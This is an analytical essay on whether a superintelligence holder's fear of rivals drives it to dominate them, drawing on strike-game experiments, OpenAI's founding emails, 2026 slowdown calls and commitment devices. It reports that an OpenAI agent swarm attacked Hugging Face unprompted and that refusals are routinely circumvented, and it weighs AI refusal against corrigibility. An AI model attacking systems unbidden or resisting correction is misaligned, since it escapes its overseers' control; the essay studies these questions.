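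Simunovic, in *The Preemptive Strike Game*, her thesis on these experiments, writes that players had no reasonable expectation of an attack. Simple arithmetic suggests otherwise for some of them. If both players push and each is equally likely to be first, striking pays once the chance that the other will strike passes a threshold:

| Study | Loss if struck (yen) | Striking pays if the chance of attack is above | Share of players who struck |
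|---|---|---|---|
| Simunovic and colleagues, first experiment | 1,000 | 18% | 50% |
| Simunovic and colleagues, second experiment | 1,000 | 18% | 30% |
| Mifune and colleagues, one against one | 400 | 40% | 42% |
| *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* | 500 | 33% | 19% |

In the two 2013 experiments, so many people struck that a player who knew how often others struck would have been right to strike too. In the 2017 study, strikers paid to prevent an attack that was too unlikely to justify the cost.

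The 2017 study also asked players about their motives. Those who struck had worried more that the other player would be faster (5.5 against 3.7 on a seven-point scale). Only 5 of the 176 students said they would be happier with a successful strike than with peace, and half of the 34 strikers said they would have preferred peace. Men struck more often than women (30 per cent against 5), which surprised the researchers because they had found no significant difference in 2013.

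Mifune and colleagues also had groups of three play after five minutes of discussion. Judging from the paper's test statistics, groups attacked other groups 44 per cent of the time but single players 72 per cent of the time. Single players attacked groups only 34 per cent of the time. The researchers had expected people to be more aggressive when they faced a group. They suggest that the groups may have wrongly assumed that a lone player would panic and strike first, or may have attacked because they had more to lose, since a strike on a group cost each of its three members 400 yen. Discussion might likewise fail to calm the five people in Harms's plan if they believed that weaker parties were about to attack in desperation.

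### When the weaker side can catch up

A game with several rounds is closer to the holder's situation. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, had 228 Australian students play in pairs for up to 13 rounds. In each round, players earned between A$1.70 and A$3.40 and could buy one "rocket" for A$1. The player with more rockets could pay A$1.50 to strike, which wiped out the victim's past earnings and 90 per cent of any future earnings. If they had equal numbers of rockets, a strike disabled both players. The striker took nothing from the victim, so players who cared only about money and expected the same of each other would never have armed or attacked.

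Strikes occurred in 13 of 29 pairs (45 per cent) when both players started with no rockets, and in 21 of 30 pairs (70 per cent) when one player started half a rocket ahead. Nine of the 30 players with the head start struck in the first round, and another eight struck later. Four others neither struck nor armed at first, and their opponents then overtook and disabled them.

Here, 17 of 30 leaders attacked someone who could not hurt them yet, compared with only 1 of 26 players in the one-sided button game, where the other player could never hurt them. The games differ in other ways, including country, stakes and number of rounds, so the comparison is rough. But it suggests being the only one able to strike now does little to reassure people if the other side may be able to strike later.

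The size of the lead mattered. Fifteen of the 21 strikes in unequal pairs came when the players were half a rocket apart, while seven of the nine peaceful pairs kept a gap of at least one and a half rockets. Since nobody could buy more than one rocket a round, a player with that larger lead could not fall behind before the next round. Controllers of a superintelligence might likewise be calmer with a long lead, provided they could see it shrinking in time to respond.

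Two changes made strikes rarer. Unequal pairs who could also bargain over an extra A$7 each round struck in only 7 of 26 cases, since a strike ended the bargaining. When players who had started equal could not see each other's rockets, strikes occurred in only 3 of 29 pairs. Secrecy made attacking very risky because a player who struck with fewer rockets disabled only themselves. A holder that could safely attack a hidden project would have less reason to hesitate, so this result may not contradict the idea that hiding a project invites attack.

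### Bargaining before a decline

In *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), Tingley tested Fearon's model of the commitment problem on 72 American students. In each round, one player proposed how to divide a dollar. The other could accept the offer, or reject it and force a lottery that cost each player 20 cents and gave the winner that dollar and every later one. The player who received the offer had a 70 per cent chance of winning the lottery in the first round and a 30 per cent chance from the second round on.

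Tingley varied the chance that play would continue after each round. At 70 per cent, the declining player had a lot to lose by waiting and, in theory, should have rejected any first offer. At 30 per cent, the player should have accepted an offer of 73 cents.

Once the students had some practice, they rejected 63 per cent of first offers when the future was long and 51 per cent when it was short. That gap could easily be chance, but it was clearer among offers of at least 70 cents, where they rejected 61 per cent when the future was long and 35 per cent when it was short. So a longer future made conflict more common, but much less sharply than Fearon's model predicts.

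Abbink, Dong and Huang tested other parts of the theory on Chinese students in *Preventive Wars* (2022). In the main version, a rising player offered a declining player part of 10 tokens, and then part of another 10. The declining player could fight at either stage for all 20, at a cost of 5 tokens to each side. The declining player's chance of winning was 80 per cent in the first stage and 30 per cent in the second. Fighting in the first stage was worth 11 tokens on average (80 per cent of 20, minus 5), more than the 10 the rising player could offer at that point.

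Declining players fought early 57 per cent of the time when their initial chance of winning was 80 per cent. When that chance was 70 per cent, fighting early was worth only 9 tokens, and the rate fell to 41 per cent. When the chance stayed at 80 per cent but the rising player's offer for the second stage was binding, the rate was 44 per cent. Non-binding promises made no detectable difference, so the declining players seem to have understood that the other side could break them.

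Binding promises helped less than they could have because many rising players promised too little. Declining players fought 60 per cent of the time when offered less than 11 tokens in total, and still fought 32 per cent of the time when offered at least 11, which in theory should have been enough.

The declining player in this game was like a superintelligence's holder facing a rising rival, except that nobody could attack the declining player. Abbink and colleagues also found that talking beforehand and playing repeatedly with the same partner reduced early fighting. Raising the cost of a fight from 5 tokens to 9 almost eliminated fighting when the first offer was large enough, while lowering the cost to 1 made fighting more common. This supports the worry that holders would be more willing to disable rivals if a superintelligence let them do it with little loss to themselves.

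### What students with buttons cannot tell us

The stakes in all these experiments were small. The Chinese students went home with about $10 on average and the Australians with about $24, and victims of an attack lost only money. Real bloodshed would probably make people hesitate more. But the danger of being struck would also be greater, which might make people more willing to strike first. Players in the preemptive strike game attacked more often in the 2013 study, where victims lost two-thirds of their money, than in the 2017 study, where they lost half.

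Almost all the players were students, who had minutes to decide and no advisers. The instructions for several of the games avoided words such as "attack", which may have made striking feel less like violence. Tingley thinks experienced leaders might behave more as the theory predicts. When he ran his game with students from a game theory course, those who had heard a lecture on repeated games rejected first offers 9 percentage points more often than those who had not, although this difference could be due to chance.

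Each player, with 1,500 yen and a button, had to think only about their own money and one stranger's, and had no one outside the game to protect. A well-meaning holder of a superintelligence would believe that the lives and freedom of billions of people depended on its decision. It might strike sooner to protect them from a worse actor, or hesitate longer because some of them would be victims of the strike.

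## Does good faith weaken the pressure or strengthen it?

A controller that cares about other people has to weigh the harm a worse actor might do to them against the harm its own precautions would cause them. Goodwill makes both harms matter more, so it could either strengthen or weaken the pressure to dominate.

Seth Herd expects good faith to hold people back. In the discussion under *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, he writes that ethical people tend to be "more timid" about risking mass destruction. A good person would not start by ordering an AI to hide and build a robot army, but someone with selfish plans might readily give that order. Herd therefore thinks the worst actor is likely to strike first and end up controlling the future.

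The opposing argument is that good faith strengthens the pressure to dominate. If a tyrant wins, a selfish controller loses its own freedom and perhaps its life. A controller that cares about everyone also minds what happens to billions of other people, so it has a much stronger reason to stop the tyrant.

### Weighing other people's interests

Let r be the chance that a worse actor wins if the holder leaves its rivals alone. Let w be the weight the holder gives to other people's interests compared with its own, so that w is 0 for a selfish holder and 1 for an impartial one. If suppressing the rivals would remove the threat completely, it pays when:

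r × (own loss + w × others' loss) > own cost + w × others' cost

Suppose a worse actor's victory would do 10 units of harm to the holder and 1,000 to everyone else, while suppression would do 2 units of harm to the holder and 20 to everyone else.

| Chance of a worse actor winning (r) | Selfish holder | Impartial holder |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Prevents 0.5 at a cost of 2, so abstains | Prevents 50.5 at a cost of 22, so acts |
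| 1% | Prevents 0.1 at a cost of 2, so abstains | Prevents 10.1 at a cost of 22, so abstains |

The selfish holder acts only if r is above 20 per cent, but the impartial one acts if it is above about 2.2 per cent. Even a little concern for others produces much of this difference. The threshold falls to 11 per cent if the holder counts other people's interests at a hundredth of its own, and to 3.6 per cent if it counts them at a tenth.

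Herd's answer is right if suppression does enough harm to other people. If it did 300 units of harm to everyone else instead of 20, perhaps because it involved bombing cities, the impartial holder would wait until r passed about 30 per cent, while the selfish one would still act at 20 per cent. With these numbers, goodwill restrains the holder only if suppression does more than 200 units of harm to others. Herd is describing that case, because he has mass destruction in mind. A superintelligence that could ruin a project by corrupting its software would make harm below 200 units more likely.

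The harm to others must include their loss of freedom under a power they cannot check. A holder that thinks suppression only means breaking a few computers will put that harm far below 200. A holder that agrees with Pettit that unchecked power makes people unfree even when nobody uses it might put the harm above 200, and its goodwill would then be a reason to hold back.

A holder that accepted Herd's argument would have another reason to act, because if decent people hesitate, most of those who strike will be the people it fears.

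### Why the holder might overestimate the danger

The impartial holder acts at 5 per cent and waits at 1 per cent, so an error of a few percentage points can determine whether it acts against its rivals. A selfish holder could make the same error and still do nothing. Goodwill thus makes a holder respond to small probabilities. People estimate these badly, and there are no past takeovers by superintelligence on which to base an estimate.

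People often misread others' motives as hostile. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis argued that leaders tend to see a rival's behaviour as more planned and more threatening than it is. When a rival does something harmful, leaders attribute it to the rival's aims and overlook the possibility that the rival was reacting to them.

The Chinese response to an American proposal in September 2026 may be an example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up, and hoped that governments, including authoritarian ones, would eventually coordinate. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Chinese side dismissed this as a "Cold War playbook", and the state-run *Global Times* called it an attempt to curb China's AI development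 and preserve American hegemony. This hostile reading had some basis, since Amodei had written that a coordinated slowdown need not sacrifice the American lead.

Secrecy makes this error worse. Suppose the holder thinks 2 per cent of rivals are dangerous, just below its threshold for acting, and then finds that one of them is hiding its work. If 90 per cent of dangerous rivals hide their work, and 60 per cent of harmless ones also do so because they fear sabotage, the chance that this rival is dangerous rises only to 3 per cent, which is still enough to make the impartial holder act. If the holder assumes that only 10 per cent of harmless rivals would hide their work, it will put the chance at 16 per cent.

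In the late 1950s, many Americans feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on this "missile gap". By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of these missiles and that the United States was ahead. American intelligence had earlier made the opposite error, expecting the first Soviet atomic bomb years later than it came. But a controller of a superintelligence who fears an irreversible defeat will worry much more about underestimating a rival than about overestimating one.

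Well-meaning people can also act too often when several of them can each act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider agents who care only about the common good and could each take a step that affects all the others. If each follows its own judgment, someone will take the step more often than is best. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this to an auction, where the winner may have overpaid because everyone else valued the item less. Similarly, the first group to attack its rivals may be the one that most overestimated r.

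For example, suppose five benevolent groups could each launch an attack that would do more harm than good. If each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging the attack worthwhile, the chance that at least one attacks is 41 per cent.

The unilateralist's curse applies most directly before anyone has a decisive advantage, while several developers could still act. A single holder of that advantage is the only one who can act, but it can misjudge the danger each time it reconsiders. Harms's rule that five principals must agree would help if their mistakes were independent, but they would probably all rely on the same AI for information.

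Bostrom and colleagues recommend a principle of conformity, under which people in this position give more weight to what the others think before acting alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes the principle and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support it. Many useful discoveries and reforms began with people who ignored the majority, but others could usually reject their ideas if they turned out badly. People living under someone with a decisive advantage would not have that option.

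### The OpenAI emails

The founders of OpenAI faced a milder form of the holder's problem. They thought a rival might gain control of extremely powerful AI, and they had to decide how much power to seek in order to prevent that.

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a May 2015 email from Sam Altman to Elon Musk. Altman wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Google owned DeepMind, then the best-known laboratory trying to build general AI. Altman and Musk announced OpenAI that December.

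Musk was intensely afraid of DeepMind, which he said was causing him "extreme mental stress" and had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy" (Tom's Hardware, *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016*). In February 2016 he guessed that DeepMind's chance of success would probably pass 10 per cent within two or three years, according to emails that OpenAI (2024) published. He added that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. This may be a sensible rule for a start-up, which risks only some wasted effort, but a holder of superintelligence that used it to decide whether to suppress rivals would attack many that it should have left alone.

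In 2017 the founders decided that OpenAI needed a for-profit company to raise money, and Musk asked to own a majority of it and be its chief executive. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He said the board would grow to 12 or 16 members and his influence would fall to about 25 per cent.

Two of his co-founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, did not trust this promise. In an email of 20 September titled "Honest Thoughts", they told Musk that his terms gave him a path to absolute control over AGI. They feared that he would keep that control "despite current intent to the contrary". They shared his worry that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, could create an "AGI dictatorship", and concluded that building a structure in which Musk could become a dictator instead would be a bad idea. They thought some other structure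 could avoid the danger, but Musk ended the talks nine minutes after their email.

So the same fear led Musk to ask for control and led Sutskever and Brockman to refuse it to him. This is evidence that fear of a worse actor leaves people more than one choice. But Sutskever and Brockman were refusing control to someone else, and they still wanted to get ahead. That July, Sutskever had proposed that OpenAI "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage".

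Brockman did accept a limit. In January 2018 he wrote that OpenAI should adopt a "better red than dead" outlook, after the Cold War slogan that communist rule was preferable to nuclear war. He meant that OpenAI would not risk destroying the world to win a close race. A controller that took this view would sometimes let a worse actor win, which the argument from fear assumes it could not accept.

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. He had just told the others that without immediate and dramatic action, Google would leave everyone else irrelevant. OpenAI later raised billions, so we can't know whether his warning would have come true without that money. But by September 2026 Alberto thought OpenAI and Anthropic dominated the frontier. Fear of Google had helped create OpenAI, and after the quarrel over who would control OpenAI, Musk founded a competitor, xAI.

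OpenAI published the emails while Musk was suing it, and its commentary focuses on his demands. The "Honest Thoughts" email also criticized Altman. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reports that Sutskever and Brockman questioned Altman's political goals and his wish to be chief executive, a job he later got.

### Staying ahead for safety's sake

People still use Altman's 2015 reasoning to argue that careful developers should build the most advanced AI themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the danger from AI depends heavily on who builds it and how. He says a careful company can develop safeguards that others copy, and can push competitors, who want the same recruits and customers, to match its practices. He calls this a "race to the top". When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks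 them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take much more interest in the practice.

Amodei admits that setting an example works better when a company leads, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and draws others into both races. He considers this a poor trade because he thinks Anthropic's safety standards are still woefully inadequate. He also points to Amodei's remark that a company can set an example without leading.

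That remark matters because if a company in second place could do nearly as much for safety, fear of careless rivals would be a weak reason to insist on first place. But Amodei has another reason, his view that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies secure a lead in powerful AI, even a temporary one. The coalition would scale up quickly and deny its adversaries chips and the equipment to make them. It would then use AI to gain military superiority, and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. Amodei hoped that the remaining adversaries would eventually find it better to accept the same bargain than to keep competing.

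The physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, replied that month in *The Hopium Wars*. He thought people were much closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so the AI would probably win such a race. He wanted countries to allow AI tools that people could control and stop AI that they couldn't, and he thought each country would have selfish reasons to do so.

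Tegmark's objection applies to someone trying to become a holder, not to a holder whose superintelligence already obeys it. Suppose that racing to stop a worse actor causes 22 units of expected harm, as suppression did earlier, and also adds 3 percentage points to the chance of an uncontrolled AI that would do as much harm as the worse actor. The added risk brings another 30.3 units, for a total of 52.3. Preventing a 5 per cent threat from the worse actor averts only 50.5 units, so an impartial developer should not race.

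Even if the coalition kept control of its AI, it could dominate countries outside it, which would have to accept its terms or face an opponent they had no hope of resisting. Amodei later placed more emphasis on limits that also apply to democracies. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes a January essay in which he calls for "accountability, norms, and guardrails for everyone", while still wanting to empower good actors to keep bad ones in check. The guardrails would protect outsiders only if someone could enforce them against the good actors.

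### The calls to slow down

The events of 2026 are the best evidence so far against the argument, because frightened developers asked others to limit them. In a July statement, senior employees of several leading AI companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. A lawsuit later cited the statement as an early sign of coordination between the companies (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

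On 12 September Amodei published his first essay on pacing. He was alarmed that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without being instructed to. He thought a more capable swarm might be able to take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace.

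These developers seem to have been in a trust dilemma, each willing to slow down if the others did. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Brockman published in November, says that the company had been making safety decisions without knowing what standards its rivals followed, and that its pause in September hurt its competitive position.

Agreement was still hard to turn into action. Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who paid for AI subscriptions filed that lawsuit, accusing the companies of breaking antitrust law. Huamani reports that the plaintiffs objected only to rivals agreeing to slow down together, not to a company slowing down by itself. But the employees had said that competition made it very difficult for a company to slow down alone. President Trump also rejected a slowdown, although on 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord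 at the White House, promising to police themselves.

Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios story, reported no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after the essay. Some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to stop training new models entirely. On 30 November Amodei proposed that Congress require risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators inside each company. He also wanted companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government to have the power to block training or releases. OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence could surpass people.

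Anthropic also slowed down without waiting for the others. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work. Smaller research projects continued. The White House accord also had some effect. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December and to have minimum internal controls by the end of January 2027.

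So fear does not always lead people to seek more control. But none of these companies had a decisive advantage, and each could still lose to the others, so a limit that applied to everyone would protect them all. They also feared their own AI, while the imagined holder does not, because its AI obeys. A holder that was already far ahead and trusted its AI would gain much less from shared limits. Amodei's restraint also did not extend to China, since he wanted to negotiate with it over safety while keeping the limits on its chip imports.

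### Can anyone tell fear from ambition?

Self-interest could also explain the calls to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf doubts that the industry should be left to regulate itself, even if Amodei's concern is genuine. According to Ya Libnan, the White House adviser David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can afford to comply and start-ups cannot.

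A frightened company and an ambitious one might have made the same proposal. Both would want a lead over dangerous rivals, rules that stop careless newcomers, and limits on what China can buy. They would also give similar reasons, and the people involved may not know which reasons moved them. In "Honest Thoughts", Sutskever and Brockman admitted that the prospect of making money in two or three years had been driving their decisions. It had kept them from pressing Musk about control, and they said they had only just realised it.

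Controllers' conduct may reveal more about their motives than their explanations do. One useful test is whether they accept safeguards that lower the threat without adding to their own power, since anyone acting only out of fear should welcome them. Musk's co-founders became suspicious of him in 2017 for a similar reason. He said he did not want to control the final AGI and hated being a chief executive, but he insisted on terms that gave him control and the chief executive title.

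The developers' conduct gives mixed results on this test:

| What the developer wanted or did | How it might lower the threat | Effect on the developer's power |
|---|---|---|
| Musk's terms for OpenAI | Helps a competitor catch up with DeepMind | Large gain for Musk |
| OpenAI's planned hardware advantage | Keeps careless rivals behind | Large gain |
| Limits on chip sales to China | Slows an authoritarian state | Gain over Chinese rivals |
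| Compulsory audits for every developer | Finds dangerous models | Less freedom, but perhaps a gain over start-ups |
| Outside evaluators inside Anthropic | Finds Anthropic's own mistakes | Small loss |
| Anthropic's six-week delay | Gives safety work time to catch up | Small loss |

Only the last two clearly pass, and Anthropic could reverse either of them. A law that let the government stop Anthropic's training would be a much harder test. Amodei has asked for such a law. No government has that power yet, so nobody can know how he would respond to an order to stop.

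The test works badly when a safeguard requires little sacrifice, because an ambitious holder will accept it to help its reputation. Suppose an observer starts out thinking fear and ambition equally likely, and 70 per cent of frightened holders would accept a certain safeguard. If only 20 per cent of ambitious holders would accept it, acceptance raises the chance that the holder is frightened to 78 per cent. If the safeguard requires so little sacrifice that 60 per cent of ambitious holders would accept it, the chance rises only to 54 per cent.

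Refusing oversight is also ambiguous, because a frightened holder might turn away outside inspectors in case one of them stole the AI, or reject a veto because it might block an urgent defence. To reduce this ambiguity, observers could offer the holder a choice of two measures that reduce the threat about equally, only one of which increases the holder's power. For example, the holder might protect people from an engineered disease by giving every country vaccines and detection equipment, or by taking control of every biology laboratory. If it kept choosing control when the alternative was about as safe, fear would no longer explain its choices.

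Observers would have to judge for themselves that the two measures were about equally safe, but the holder's AI might be the only expert whose opinion counted. They would also need to run the test early, because once the holder had a decisive advantage, it could accept any safeguard, wait until the inspectors were satisfied, and then remove the safeguard.

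## Could the holder be safe without dominating?

If the holder can remove a safeguard whenever it likes, its rivals have little reason to relax. A holder that wanted to leave them alone would have to bind itself in a way they could believe. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would refrain from "trampling", which means using a decisive advantage to threaten their survival as countries. Adversaries who believed this would have less reason to attack, so the United States would have less to fear from them.

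But a holder could keep the promise and still dominate people abroad, because a country can survive while a stronger one watches its laboratories and disables its AI projects.

### Why a promise may not last

Patell and Guest see two main obstacles. The first is that the holder may become much stronger after it makes the promise, so a penalty that would deter it today may not deter it later. A trillion-dollar penalty is about 3 per cent of what the American economy produces in a year. If AI made that economy ten times larger, the same penalty would be about 0.3 per cent.

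The second obstacle is that intentions change. New leaders take office, and current leaders may want more as overwhelming power comes within reach. Nobody has ever held that much power, so adversaries may assume the worst about how the holder would use it.

One of Patell and Guest's models shows how much doubt of this kind a rival can tolerate. The rival must decide whether to attack before the other state gains its advantage. An attack costs the rival c, and being trampled later would cost it V. If p is the chance that a state which means well today will turn aggressive, the rival holds off only if:

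p ≤ c/V

Suppose c is 10 and V is 100, so the rival holds off if p is at most 10 per cent. If each change of leadership has a 5 per cent chance of putting an aggressor in charge, the chance of getting at least one aggressor is 9.75 per cent over two changes and 14.3 per cent over three, so the rival would hold off if it expected two changes but not if it expected three.

Real rivals would be less certain than the worst case assumes. They may doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, or that the United States will get it. If a rival gives each of these a 50 per cent chance, it holds off as long as p is no more than 40 per cent, which allows for nine changes of leadership. It may also expect to catch up eventually, in which case the promise only has to last until then. Patell and Guest therefore think restraint is much more practical than it looks in the worst case.

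But once a holder had openly won its advantage, the first two doubts would be gone. Its rivals could no longer do much to stop it, so it would also have lost its main selfish reason to reassure them. It would need to bind itself before that point.

### Four ways to pay for trust

Talk is cheap, so states try to show that they mean what they say by accepting a cost. Patell and Guest use a classification by the political scientist Kai Quek:

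| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Does the cost depend on what it does later? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | A public promise that would be embarrassing to break |
| Sunk | Now | No | Mobilising troops |
| Instalment | Later | No | Maintaining a base in an ally's country |
| Reducible | Now | Yes, it recovers the cost if it keeps its word | A deposit |

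Sunk costs are a familiar way to show that a threat is serious, but they cannot show restraint. Suppose each side would lose 10 in a preventive attack. An aggressive state would gain 50 from crushing its rival, while a restrained one would gain nothing. The rival will attack unless the state first proves its goodwill by spending some amount.

A restrained state would spend up to 10 to avoid the attack, because it would lose 10 if attacked. An aggressive state would spend up to 60, because it would avoid that loss and also gain the 50. The aggressive state can therefore match anything a restrained state is willing to spend, so the spending doesn't show which kind of state it is. Instalment costs fail for the same reason.

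Tying hands can work because only a state that breaks its promise incurs the penalty. If the penalty is 30, an aggressive state can make the promise, break it and still gain 20. If the penalty is at least 50, it gains nothing by breaking the promise. Both kinds of state would make such a promise, so the rival still can't tell them apart, but it no longer needs to. A deposit of 50 would have the same effect.

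A penalty that large is hard to find. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit. Other governments usually punish bad faith by refusing to cooperate later, which would matter little to a state that no longer needed their cooperation.

### When the state that promises is afraid

In a variant of the model, Patell and Guest suppose that leaving the rival alone also has a cost, r, because the rival may catch up and become dangerous. They apply this cost only to the aggressive state. But the argument from fear concerns a holder who is both well-meaning and afraid, so r should apply to the restrained state too.

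Suppose r is 20 for both. The restrained state still sees no value in crushing its rival for its own sake, but doing so would avoid a loss of 20, so a penalty below 20 will no longer make it keep its word. The aggressive state would also be giving up the gain of 50, so it needs a penalty of at least 70. Goodwill therefore makes the necessary penalty much smaller, but doesn't remove the need for one.

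Fear may also stop a decent state from making the promise. If the penalty were large enough to bind it, the state would lose 20 by keeping its word. Refusing would provoke the attack, but the state would lose only 10 from that, and in this model the attack ends the contest. The frightened state would therefore refuse, and its rival would probably take the refusal as a sign of aggression. With these numbers, a larger penalty cannot solve the problem until something brings the fear below 10.

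### What a government could do now

Patell and Guest propose several ordinary measures that they think might together reassure adversaries, though each would be too weak alone. One is regular diplomacy, which gives adversaries fresh evidence about whether the government's intentions are changing, whereas a single assurance proves little. The government could also appoint officials with a record of caution about using force, and write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that tell AI developers how their systems should behave.

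It could also give Congress more control over a first strike, but the wording would matter. A bill introduced in 2014 would have required the president to consult Congress about significant armed conflicts, defined as combat operations that involve members of the armed forces and last, or are expected to last, more than a week. That definition might not cover an AI-enabled attack, which could involve no soldiers and end within hours.

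Covert action is harder to control. The president normally has to notify the intelligence committees before it begins, but exceptions in the law could keep most of Congress uninformed indefinitely. Sabotage of rival AI projects would probably be covert, so removing these exceptions might do more to reassure rivals than a public declaration against war.

Some of these measures could alarm the people they are meant to reassure. If the government announced new rules for AI-designed weapons, adversaries might conclude that it expected to have them soon. Congress can also check a president on behalf of American voters, but a scientist in another country whose laboratory the president wanted to shut down would have no representative in Congress.

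### Taking the option away

Patell and Guest also consider "foreclosure guarantees", which would make it very difficult or impossible for the United States to trample anyone. This is closer to what Pettit's account requires for people to be free from domination. A penalty makes interference less likely, but the holder can still choose to accept the penalty and interfere. If the holder cannot interfere, other people no longer depend on its goodwill.

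One guarantee could be that American AI systems lack certain abilities, such as designing a weapon that would defeat every other country. Special chips might enforce such limits, though their designers think the chips could take several years to develop. Another could be that the systems have these abilities but refuse to use them, even when their operator asks.

Neither version is possible yet. Developers cannot reliably make AI refuse, because users keep finding ways around the restrictions. Adversaries would also have to check that the known AI systems were safe and that no secret ones existed, which might mean tracking a large share of the country's computing power. One inspection would not be enough, because anyone with a model's trained parameters can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing.

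Even a perfect guarantee about AI might not cover what people do with its discoveries. An AI that refused to design weapons could still do research in physics or biology that soldiers later turned into weapons. Forbidding all such research would sacrifice many of the AI's benefits.

Patell and Guest then turn to three more speculative devices.

**Escrow.** The United States could give a third party something valuable and forfeit it if it trampled a rival. Money might not work, since the holder could wait for its return and then attack, or become too rich to miss it. Patell and Guest prefer AI chips. The United States could keep many of its chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely, and that country could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. An aggressive holder might try to capture the chips by force, but it would have to succeed in two places at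 once. If it had an independent 90 per cent chance of success in each, its overall chance would be 81 per cent. (For a deposit that AI could not make plentiful, they suggest historical artefacts.)

**Active shields** are weapons that work only in defence. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed them in *Engines of Creation*, his 1980s book about nanotechnology. Rivals would need to know that the limits were real, that such weapons made up a large enough share of the arsenal, and that the weapons couldn't be fooled. If a shield has to detect whether its country is under attack, its owner might fake an attack in order to use it, or an enemy might hide a real one. Patell and Guest think a missile that disables itself outside a permitted area would be easier to trust, because it only has to determine its own location.

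**Automatic degradation.** If the United States struck first, a mechanism could automatically destroy or lock some of the country's important assets, for example by cutting power to military data centres. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a similarly structured rule. If one party complained of serious violations, United Nations sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. A machine that acted without a vote would be harder for a powerful state to block, but false alarms would be dangerous. With a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm each year, the chance of at least one in 20 years would be about 18 per cent, even if no enemy tried to trigger the machine.

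Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such limits on its sovereignty today, and that it is far from obvious that it should. They propose the devices for a situation where the danger of preventive war is high enough to justify drastic measures.

### Can an obedient AI make its owner's promises believable?

All these devices would also have to withstand the holder's own superintelligence. If the AI always obeyed, the holder could order it to fool the shield or recover the chips. Its obedience would protect the holder from the AI, but would give everyone else no protection from the holder.

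An AI that refused to crush rivals could make the holder's promise believable, and could keep refusing after a coup or a change of leadership. But it would not be purely corrigible, and Potham and Harms treat such refusals as failures.

Anthropic took a middle course in the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes how it wants its Claude models to behave. Claude must never help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate power over society, even if Anthropic asks. The reason is that AI could replace the people whose cooperation rulers used to need, a danger that Forethought's report on coups also describes. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to refuse, as a soldier or official might have done. But it also wants Claude not to use lies, sabotage, escape or resistance to retraining to stop Anthropic.

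This combination lets Anthropic correct a bad rule, but it limits how much protection the refusal gives. If the AI refused, its holder could retrain it until it agreed, or build another one. The constitution also doesn't cover some models Anthropic trains for special purposes.

Much also depends on what counts as illegitimate. Anthropic asks Claude to consider whether people gain power through a fair process, remain accountable, and act openly. A secret campaign of sabotage would do badly on all three tests. A frightened holder might do better by asking its own legislature to approve the campaign, even though the people whose projects it destroyed would have no vote.

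To make a refusal permanent, the holder would have to give up the ability to retrain the AI. The AI would also have to refuse to help build any successor that lacked the same rule. Patell and Guest point out that safety researchers usually want to be able to change an AI's goals if those goals turn out to be wrong, and this would prevent that. A tyrant could use the same technique to make malicious rules permanent.

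Even a good rule could become harmful. Suppose an AI will never help violate another country's sovereignty, and a government begins killing part of its own population. The AI might refuse to help anyone stop the killing. If the AI were corrigible, its principal could make an exception in this case, but the principal could also exempt itself from the rule.

Rendall and colleagues note that advanced AI might let countries make binding commitments, which would create opportunities for coercive diplomacy as well as cooperation. A state could make a threat binding by instructing an AI to retaliate in some terrible way and giving up the power to call it off. Patell and Guest worry that once adversaries knew the United States could make binding commitments, they would demand more of them, including some it should not accept.

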